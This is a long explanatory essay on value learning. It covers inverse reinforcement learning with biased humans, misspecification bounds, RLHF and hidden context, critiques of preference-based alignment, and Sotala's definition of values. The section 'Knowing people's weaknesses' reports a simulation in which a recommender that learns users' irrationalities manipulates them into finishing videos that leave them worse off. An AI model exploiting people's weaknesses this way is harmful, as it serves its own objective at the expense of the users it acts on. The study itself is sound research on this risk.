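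Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1 and that Alice values a doughnut at 6 and the café at 12. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is three steps away in the other direction and counts as 6/4 = 1.5. The café is six steps away and counts as 12/7 ≈ 1.7, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut counts as 6 and the café, two steps further on, counts as only 12/3 = 4, so she buys the doughnut. If she had valued the café at less than 10.5, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if she had valued it at more than 18, she would have walked past the second one. An observer can therefore infer from her failure of will that she values the café between 1.75 and 3 times as much as the doughnut.

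The program that Evans and colleagues wrote tests how well every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise explains the observed route. After three episodes in which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A model that did not allow for inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues put the same question to 50 people, and 54 per cent chose the café. This is weak support, because an even split is within the reported margin of 7 points. Even a clear majority would only have shown that the program's inferences match those of onlookers, who may be wrong about what somebody values. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

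### Errors as evidence

Alice's detour revealed more than walking straight to the café would have. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They took the equation an ideal planner uses to calculate values and altered one part at a time. For example, they shortened the planner's horizon to model short-sightedness and inflated the probability of good outcomes to model optimism. They then told the learner exactly which alteration they had made. In small random environments, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person.

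In one driving simulation, a learner tried to infer which of four reward functions a driver had, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her and merged normally otherwise, so watching her eliminated about half of the possibilities.

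Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the apple, whether it is slightly or enormously better than the doughnut, while a Boltzmann-rational person mistakenly takes the doughnut more often when the difference is small.

These benefits depend on having the right human model. When Chan and colleagues made the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its final estimates were sometimes worse than its initial ones. A rough description of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A learner whose model included a person's short-sightedness, but not its degree, usually did better than one that treated the person's errors as random noise.

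Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether it was inferred correctly. Researchers could ask their subjects what they wanted, but interpreting the replies would require assumptions about which biases affect them.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys them, and try to help by deleting the draft so that the student can write it again.

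Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's moves from a map and a reward function. To infer an unknown reward, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's moves matched the demonstrator's. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone could not separate planner from reward, so they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also either supplied the true rewards for some tasks or started the network as a near-optimal planner.

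The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. They included short-sighted, overconfident and time-inconsistent agents, each with and without random noise. The main measure was the percentage of the maximum reward that a system earned when it acted on what it had inferred.

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Reward earned, average of all twelve | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted in new mazes, optimal demonstrator |
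|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Network and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning formula, assumed near-optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

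Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong model. But an exact planner earned 98 per cent when its assumption was true, about ten points more than any network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks' inaccuracy outweighed what they gained by adapting. Learning compares better in their averages than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner earned less than 9 per cent with two of the noisy demonstrators.

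The last two rows are directly relevant to Christiano's claim that predictive accuracy cannot be used to choose a model of mistakes. The network with no starting assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves best but inferred nearly worthless rewards, while the exact planner predicted them worst and inferred the best rewards. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers the prediction scores. The quality of the inferred rewards depended mostly on the assumption that people are roughly competent.

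### How wrong the model can be

Any model of a person will be slightly wrong, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges. The practical question is whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to environments with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model and any finite record of behaviour, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues alter the model's probabilities only at the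 exact actions in the record, and there is no reason to expect real biases to line up with a dataset in this way.

The optimistic result has the form

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model underestimates the probability of the person's actual choices. The constant c reflects how sharply choices distinguish one reward from another. Halving the model's error halves the bound. For Pete, the error is about 0.61 per choice, the same quantity that produced odds of 460 to 1 after ten mornings, so the theorem guarantees little about him.

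The bound depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition, but they also found that the reward error behaved as the theorem predicts for several natural biases.

The researchers also tested ten human volunteers on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model of humans from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of the volunteers. This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number, and the volunteers were clearly trying to land on the pad.

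Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model are harmless. They concluded that for an error to be harmless, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the person's own. If Pete's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers rewards twice as large, which still rank his options correctly. The open box causes a harmful error, because it makes Pete behave like someone who prefers doughnuts.

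*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the harm done by a wrong model. It criticizes the squared distance that Hong and colleagues had used, because that measure puts a reward function close to its exact opposite if both contain only small numbers. The paper's own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. It concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

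A wrong discount rate can illustrate the danger. Suppose the learner assumes that Pete discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step, while his true factor is 0.95. Suppose also that his reward function might include a reward of 90 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 100 for leaving one step later. At 0.9, the penalty is worth 90 when he enters, so it cancels the reward and the learner can't tell whether his reward function includes the pair. At 0.95, the penalty is worth 95, so each visit leaves him 5 worse off. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9, but at 0.95 avoiding the kitchen would matter more to Pete than anything else.

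A learner biased toward small rewards would be very unlikely to produce such a scheme, so the example rules out a guarantee but doesn't show what will happen in practice. The optimistic theorem is also limited because it assumes that the data identify a single reward function. Better models of humans should usually help, but nobody has shown how good a model of a whole person would have to be.

### People who are still learning

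All these models treat error as a fixed habit. But a person who has just joined a film service makes mistakes because they do not yet know which films they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone whose choices improve with experience.

The paper first assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the person's best option almost as well as the person can, by guessing that it is their latest choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's. But no method can reliably discover how the other options compare. Someone who always watches thrillers may care only about thrillers or may like every genre equally. They make the same choices and have no regret in either case, so the observer can never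 tell which is true.

The observer can do more if the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of their own rewards converge on the truth. Such a person keeps trying second-best options at a rate that depends on how good those options are. The observer can therefore count how often the person chooses each option and invert the Boltzmann formula to estimate the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error in these estimates falls roughly tenfold when the record becomes a hundred times longer. They conjecture other guarantees for this kind of person, including one on finding the best option.

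The proof assumes that the observer knows β and that experience eventually corrects the person's errors. If the sight of the box still tempts Pete after twenty years, more observation will only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

Language models have brought a version of Boltzmann rationality into wide use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They fit a reward function r to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

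P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If raters prefer A 80 per cent of the time, A scores 1.39 more than B, the same margin as in the example of Pete's doughnut. The formula assumes that all raters share one reward function and that their errors depend only on the gap between the scores. If raters regularly mistake confidence for accuracy, the fitted function rewards confidence.

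The formula also treats disagreement as noise, even when raters disagree because they have different needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem as one of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the data.

Suppose people rate recipes, and 40 per cent of them are allergic to peanuts. The others slightly prefer peanut noodles to sesame noodles. The reward function has no information about the allergies, so it scores peanut noodles higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. That score represents a mild majority preference, although the recipe would endanger the 40 per cent who are allergic.

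Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two options and raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they win against the others. If the developers add plain rice to the recipes, everyone might prefer sesame noodles to rice, while only the allergic raters prefer rice to peanut noodles. Peanut noodles would then win 60 per cent of their comparisons, sesame noodles 70 per cent and rice 20 per cent. Sesame noodles would now come first, although nobody had changed their mind about the noodles. The developers would have settled a conflict between two groups of people by choosing which answers to compare, perhaps without anyone noticing the conflict.

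Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can use a wide range as a warning of hidden context, but they can't determine from it whose preference should prevail.

### Knowing people's weaknesses

A better human model describes people's errors more accurately, and a system could use that description to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values. A system that has learned only people's values has to offer them something they value to achieve its goals, whereas a system that has learned only their irrationalities can do so without giving them anything in return.

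In the simulation, a service recommends one video a day from a fresh set of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that bear on the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit irrationalities. D is the squared distance between the first five features and the user's preferences, and E is the squared distance between the other five and the user's weaknesses. The user finishes the video with probability exp(−D − E), but the benefit to the user, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100·D.

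A user has a 45 per cent chance of finishing a video with D = 0.05 and E = 0.75, and gains 5 by watching it. The service instead recommends a video with D = 0.15 and E = 0.15, which the user has a 74 per cent chance of finishing but which leaves them 5 worse off.

Across 150 simulated users, a video service that had information on both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them worse off by an average of 2.4. When a service always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only 46 per cent but were better off by about 3. Among the services designed to get videos finished, the one that started with information only on preferences did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it inferred users' weaknesses.

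Gorman and Armstrong built part of this result into the simulation by assuming that exploiting a weakness never benefits the user. The harm also depends on the service's goal, since a system whose goal was Pete's health could use the same knowledge to close the box. But they point out that developers will probably find the right normative assumptions by trial and error. Until they do, the system has the wrong goal while it learns how people's weaknesses can be exploited.

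They advise that an AI should learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour. A learner that relies on Pete's behaviour cannot learn his values directly, because it must know how the open box affects him before it can discount the doughnuts as evidence of what he values.

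## Why preferences do not define values, and what a definition must do

Even a learner with a perfect model of how the open box affects Pete would produce only a reward function or a utility function. Sotala argues that such a function does not amount to Pete's values, and he starts his case for a psychological definition of values with this argument.

### From a ranking to a number

Decision theory starts with a preference ordering. Given options A and B, a person prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's ordering of gambles meets four conditions, they choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states the conditions as follows.

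- Completeness: the person can rank any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: their preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities.
- Independence: their preference between A and B stays the same if both choices also carry the same fixed chance of some third outcome C.

Suppose that Pete, when he is away from the kitchen, ranks an apple first, a doughnut second and getting nothing last. Let the apple have a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. Continuity implies that he likes some chance of an apple exactly as much as a guaranteed doughnut. If that chance is 60 per cent, the doughnut's utility is 0.6. Independence implies that he can substitute that gamble wherever a doughnut is a possible outcome and like the result equally, so a 50 per cent chance of a doughnut has a utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. He must therefore prefer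 a 40 per cent chance of an apple, which has a utility of 0.4, although nobody has offered him that choice.

The 0.6 summarises which swaps Pete would accept, but not why he would accept them. Economists have done very well without knowing people's reasons. A shopkeeper who wants to know how many umbrellas she will sell at a higher price needs sales figures from other prices, but she doesn't need to know how her customers feel about rain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the approach, call it wildly successful and credit it with influencing sociology, law and cognitive science as well as economics.

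Critics usually object that real people break the conditions, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed. Sotala considers this "far from being the most serious problem" and objects more to treating preferences as black boxes with no internal structure.

### Four objections

People can be in conflict with themselves. Sotala borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a drug addict wants a drug but also wants not to want it. He also describes "Less Is More", a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and the other with two. The child knows that they will get the treats from the tray they did *not* point at, but three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. If we infer preferences from choices, we have to conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. Sotala presumes that they were unhappy with the result, though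 he notes that the researchers did not report the children's reactions.

The second objection is that a ranking ignores inner experience. People can want things without liking them, and Sotala thinks that things they both want and like should count for more. Third, a black box does not model how values change. Fourth, it gives no way to extend old values to new questions, such as whether a landowner may forbid aeroplanes to fly over their land.

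The treat test shows that choices can fail to reflect preferences, but a utility function could still describe what the children want. An economist could say that they prefer five treats and can't yet stop themselves from pointing at what they want. On this account, the error is in the planner, as defined earlier, and a learner with a good model of humans would recover the right preference.

### What a richer utility function can hold

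That reply is part of a broader defence of utility functions, that they aren't limited to goods like apples and doughnuts. An outcome can include how a person feels and what the person wants to want. A reader commenting on Sotala's 2015 post made this point with a simulated person whose decisions depend on random numbers supplied by an overseeing AI. If the AI looks ahead to see where each number leads, it can't avoid making the person's decisions for them. Someone who values free will might therefore care about what the AI *knows*, as well as what it does. Sotala agreed that human values often refer to things that are hard to define as objective states of the world.

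The addict fits too, if the outcomes include his craving. These utilities are invented.

| | Takes the drug | Does not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the craving | 4 | 1 |
| Has no craving | 0 | 10 |

He takes the drug while the craving lasts, because 4 is more than 1. He would also accept a treatment that removed the craving, because 10 is more than 4. A single consistent utility function contains both the desire for the drug and the desire to be rid of that desire.

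But this addict has no regrets about any particular dose. Another addict might believe, even as he takes the drug, that he would do better to hold out. To describe him, we have to change the 1 to something like a 6, and then he takes the drug although abstaining has the higher utility. We can't infer the 6 from his choices, because he chooses the drug, so we have to find it by other means and explain why he fails to act on it. The defence therefore keeps the utility function as a format but gives up the idea that choices define its contents.

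Much the same is true of inner experience. A utility function can include enjoyment, but if people choose what they want, their choices won't reveal how much weight enjoyment should have. Changes in what people value are harder to accommodate. A function that ranks whole lives can rank a life in which someone comes to love opera above one in which she never does. But it doesn't predict whether she will come to love it, or whether she would later regret that change, and a value learner would need such predictions to warn people about predictable regrets, as Sotala wants.

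This exchange strengthens the objection about new cases. A utility function over all possible outcomes already assigns a number to every future invention, so no case is new to it, but a learner has to infer the function from past cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps this person likes apples more. But if utility can depend on any sequence of events, a function like the one in the greedy account of Pete fits equally well, giving 1 to exactly this series of purchases and 0 to everything else. That function can't predict what the person would do if offered a pear. Defining outcomes richly enough to include promises, cravings and free will also allows many more of these useless functions to match the data.

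Sotala's objections therefore show that something besides a person's choices has to determine which utility function is the right one. They leave open whether a utility function can represent the person's values.

### The preferentist approach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a wider set of assumptions, which they call "preferentist". Preferentists hold that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, and that rational agents maximise expected utility. They also hold that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy some aggregate of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these theses as a cluster of views, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

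Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the claim about how people act, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. "Better than" is a *thin* concept, with no content beyond the ranking, while health, beauty and helpfulness are *thick* concepts, which combine description with praise. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, means working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, combines the evaluations where possible, and then decides.

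Sometimes the verdicts do not combine into a single ranking. The paper's example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank these options, which is different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in the new country would decide the choice, and for many people it would not. No utility function can represent this inability to rank, however rich its outcomes are, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

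Defenders of expected utility reply that people with such gaps can be led into certain loss. Suppose a woman has an offer of a good job in the secure country. She swaps it for staying in the democracy, since she does not rank one above the other. She then swaps that for a worse job in the secure country, again without going against her preferences, and ends up with something she likes less than the original offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Thornley and by Petersen, that one should never accept an option worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the second swap and avoids the loss. A drawback is that two people facing the same choice may have to act differently because they gave up different options earlier. That seems tolerable, and many decision theorists already reject completeness as a requirement of rationality.

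Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are worth having. This is a problem for an AI built to satisfy one person's preferences when those preferences change. If the changes come from learning, the AI could aim at what the person would want if better informed. But people also adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings, and preferences formed this way are no better informed than the earlier ones. If the AI instead satisfies whatever the person wants at the time, it may benefit from changing what they want.

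Aggregating preferences also raises the question of what the data measure. In the paper's hypothetical survey, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. The same people might think, all things considered, that no company should offer one, so the total depends on which question the developers asked. RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions, which differs from judging what they want for their own lives.

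Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for tasks such as buying groceries or checking homework, where people are generally willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general assistant, they would replace preferences with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected by the system would negotiate. But one of those standards is that the assistant understands and respects the values of the person it helps, so their proposal still needs an account of values.

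Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hope to get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that people's errors come from a sensible use of limited time and brainpower. A learner that assumed this would have grounds to reject the reversed account of Pete, in which he reliably pursues the opposite of what he wants. But the assumption is still normative, and they come close to saying so when they recommend it partly because it tries to make sense of people as rational. They describe their arguments as brief and do not claim to have decisively refuted any one thesis.

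### What alignment researchers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for evidence of how common the preferentist habit is. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each and searched a database for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted the 576 results by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the five annotators, all co-authors, then answered a list of questions about each remaining paper.

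Agreement in the table below is the percentage of cases in which annotators gave the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question about the paper | Main finding | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 86% | 0.47 |
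| Does it treat values as measurable? | 90% do | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do, openly or implicitly | 84% | 0.37 |
| Is its description of values thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 53% | 0.24 |
| Does it treat values as static or dynamic? | 53% static | 51% | 0.13 |

Smart and colleagues put the average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average about 70. They discussed some of their disagreements and left others unresolved. The findings on preferences, measurability and utility maximisation are reasonably firm. (Kappa tends to be low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, because annotators would then often agree by chance.) The 79 per cent figure is less reliable, and the finding on static values is close to worthless because the annotators agreed about as often as two people tossing coins would.

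The choice of starting papers matters more. Three of the four developed or applied RLHF, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues say the 87 per cent figure is not surprising. The survey is good evidence about research up to 2024 that grew out of RLHF, but much weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

Some papers in the sample leave values undefined deliberately. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that alignment researchers can postpone the philosophy of human values. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. Stating this limit seems the right way to use preferences without defining values, because readers then know what the model is aligned to.

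### Sotala's criteria and Sezener's proposal

Sotala published a list of requirements for a definition of values in 2015 and revised it in 2016. The revised list has eight criteria. The first four test whether a definition is correct, and the last four test whether it would help build a value learner.

Sotala applied them to the only earlier proposal he knew of that came close to defining human values for AI safety. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. As Sotala describes it, the framework models a person as an agent that maximises a sum of rewards, and the person's values are whatever program generates those rewards. The framework considers every possible program and weights each by a rule from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which halves a program's starting probability for each extra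 bit of length. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts out 1,024 times as probable. The framework then updates these probabilities using the person's actions.

| Criterion | What a definition must do | Sotala's 2016 verdict on Sezener |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Fit what is known about people, and at least predict typical behaviour | Leaves room for realistic and unrealistic models alike |
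| Compatible with individual variation | Work for everyone, including people whom psychologists rarely study | Met, since any program can be a candidate |
| Testable | Make predictions specific enough to check | Too general |
| Integrated with existing theories | Fit with fields such as neuroscience, moral psychology and economics | Possible, but not attempted |
| Suited to modelling different values exhaustively | Include abstract and personal values, such as freedom from manipulation | Possible in principle, but simplicity may not lead to the plausible candidates |
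| Suited to conflicts and higher-order desires | Model inner conflicts and how people resolve them | A single reward function seems to exclude them |
| Suited to changing values | Predict how values would change after given events | Possible in principle, with the same difficulty of finding the right program |
| Suited to generalising | Apply existing values when the world, or people's understanding of it, changes | No obvious way, unless the program happens to generalise as the person would |

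The 2015 list lacked the criteria on individual variation and exhaustive modelling. It began instead with usefulness for AI safety engineering, which Sotala treated as the requirement behind all the others. He also required a definition to be "functional", meaning that it explains how values drive behaviour in enough detail to simulate an agent that has them. Sezener's definition did well on usefulness because it includes an equation for the probability that any given program is the right one. No computer can evaluate the equation exactly, though approximations may be possible. The definition did badly on the functional criterion because the reward program is another black box. In 2015 Sotala read Sezener's reward function as essentially unchanging, but a year later he allowed that it could reward the same observation differently at different times.

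Sotala's doubts about simplicity were too mild. Sezener's framework lets a person's decision-making be as complicated as their rewards, so Armstrong and Mindermann's later argument against Occam's razor applies to it, as does the version in the post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. The simplest program that explains Pete's actions might assign no reward to anything he does.

Sotala's criteria aren't neutral. He drew several of them from his own objections to utility functions, and when he published the first list he also had in mind a definition that he thought could meet every item. The criteria are still sensible, and Sezener's proposal fails some of them for reasons unrelated to Sotala's alternative. The more serious problem is that a definition could meet all eight criteria without settling whether an AI acting for Pete should serve his craving or his worry about his health.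 It could describe both, explain how each arose, and correctly predict that he gives in to the craving at eleven o'clock. It could do the same for everyone else, in old situations and new ones.

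## Sotala's definition: values as concepts that carry learned feeling

In 2016, Sotala proposed a definition of values based on where feelings such as Pete's craving and his worry about his health come from. In this account, a brain learns which situations tend to lead to reward, groups them into concepts, and attaches a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to each concept. A person's values are the concepts that carry such feelings. Sotala argues for this definition in steps, from evolution through reinforcement learning to the psychology of emotion, and some steps have much better support than others.

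### From fitness to reward

Natural selection favours traits that help an organism and its relatives to leave surviving offspring, which biologists measure as inclusive fitness. An animal never observes its inclusive fitness, so it can't learn to raise it by trial and error. But it can feel hunger and pain and taste ripe fruit, so selection should favour animals whose built-in rewards lead them to behave in ways that raise fitness.

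Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea precise. An agent with reward function r spends its life in one of a range of possible environments, and its life produces a history h. A fitness function F gives that history a number. The optimal reward function is the r that maximises

E[F(h)]

which is the average fitness over all those environments. The agent has no access to F and learns only from r.

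One of their simulations included a childhood. Each creature lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box normally contained food. When the creature opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. The box closed again after a random interval. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the creature did in childhood could raise its fitness.

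Singh and colleagues searched more than 54,000 reward functions for the one that led creatures to eat most often. The best function penalised hunger by 0.05 per step, but only 0.01 while a box was half open. Creatures with this function learned to open boxes during childhood, although the boxes gave them no food then, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared at step 10,000. Creatures rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point.

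In another simulation, drinking did not directly increase fitness, but thirsty creatures could not eat. The best reward function included a small penalty for thirst. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that creatures did not eat often enough.

Sotala takes results like these to explain why people might enjoy play and exploration for their own sake. They show that this could happen, but Singh and colleagues chose to let the reward depend on the state of the boxes, among other features, so the search had a good chance of finding a reward for opening them. Sandbrink et al. (2024) later set up a similar problem, in which a system learns across many simulated lifetimes which motivation earns the most within a lifetime.

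Sotala later made the first step more precise in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He calls it technically incorrect to say that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, because evolution selects for particular traits that help with survival and reproduction. This correction doesn't undermine the 2016 argument, which only requires that the rewards were useful in the past. Sotala also suggests, contrary to Soares's comparison with contraceptives, that evolution might be weak evidence that an AI would continue to optimise human values as it became more capable.

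### From reward to concepts

Built-in rewards can cover only what stays the same across environments. Evolution could give people an aversion to injury but not to a specific street. Singh and colleagues assign knowledge of a particular environment to the value function, which an agent learns during its lifetime.

A brain that stored a separate value for every situation would learn very slowly, because no situation occurs exactly the same way twice. Sotala imagines a state s1 in which some action brings a reward, and four other states, s2 to s5, each one action away from s1. An organism would benefit from developing a single concept that covers s2 to s5 and treating it as closely related to its concept of s1. It could then learn something about all four states from a good or bad experience in any one of them.

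His evidence that concepts work this way comes from an agent that DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent's representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar values, even when they looked different, and further apart if the screens looked alike but had different values. This is weak evidence about people. DeepMind had trained the network to output values, so one would expect its representations to sort screens by value. People also have many concepts, such as "triangle" and "Wednesday", that seem to group things by something other than reward.

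The definition requires only some concepts to work this way. Sotala suggests that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that people come to value these concepts and situations for their own sake. He adds that affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept, might encode at least part of the value function. In support, he cites studies in which people's feelings about an idea predicted what they did, and one in which rats' liking for salt depended on whether their bodies lacked it.

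### A robbery in Mill Lane

A value function also spreads from one state to the states that lead to it. Suppose Ruth walks home from the station over a footbridge, past a corner shop and down Mill Lane. Every place on the route has a value of 0 until someone robs her in Mill Lane, an experience with a reward of −100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of each place is

V(place) = reward there + 0.9 · V(next place)

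Mill Lane's value drops to −100 at once. Each time Ruth pictures the walk from the station, she updates the values of the earlier places in order, using the current value of the place that comes next.

| | Station | Footbridge | Corner shop | Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the robbery | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| After picturing the walk once | 0 | 0 | −90 | −100 |
| After picturing it twice | 0 | −81 | −90 | −100 |
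| After picturing it three times | −72.9 | −81 | −90 | −100 |

Ruth now dreads getting off the train, although nothing bad has ever happened to her at the station. Sotala sees the same pattern in people who fear snakes. They may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one, and later about whatever leads to such occasions.

Suppose the police catch the robber and Ruth starts using Mill Lane again. If each safe walk halves her estimate, it rises to −50 after the first walk and is above −1 after the seventh, and her estimates for the other places recover too. Sotala calls a value *instrumental* if it fades in this way once the concept is no longer associated with the original source of reward, and *intrinsic* if it would remain without that source. For example, a woman whose parents praised her for telling the truth may still care about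 honesty after they have died. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Sotala's argument, describes people as coming to value inherently the states that lead to high reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't explain this. A value function is a forecast of reward, so an accurate one would fall to 0 for honesty when the praise stopped, just as it rose to 0 for Mill Lane. A value could outlast its source if the person never tested the forecast, as would happen if Ruth never went back to Mill Lane. Otherwise, the concept must have become rewarding in itself. Sotala seems to have this in mind, because he counts moral intuitions and the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions as sources of reward. Telling a lie would then feel bad, and that feeling would act as a punishment, which would maintain the value without the parents' praise.

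But Sotala gives no rule for which values become self-sustaining, and fears can do so too. If Ruth panics every time she enters Mill Lane, even a safe walk is a bad experience, and her estimate may never recover. Her phobia would then be an intrinsic value on the same terms as the other woman's honesty. (Play is a separate case. Singh and colleagues treat its reward as built in from birth, so it has no earlier source to outlast.)

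### Emotions and moral intuitions

Sotala uses research on emotion to explain where many of the rewards come from. According to appraisal theories, an emotion results from a person's evaluation of an event, so very different events can cause the same emotion. Someone feels sad after judging that they have permanently lost something, whether because a parent has died or because they see the birth of a child as the end of their earlier life. One psychological account adds that if people learned to clone themselves, a man who wanted this ability and believed he had lost it would feel sad too.

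An appraisal therefore groups situations by something that mattered in evolution, such as loss or threat, and a learner can use it to decide which situations to treat as similar. Sotala infers that the optimal reward function for human ancestors probably rewarded emotions that reflect desirable states and penalized emotions that reflect undesirable ones. He cites a simulation by Marinier and Laird in which an agent with simple appraisals learned faster than one that received feedback only at its goal. Any frequent and accurate feedback would presumably have helped, so the simulation shows only that emotions could play this role.

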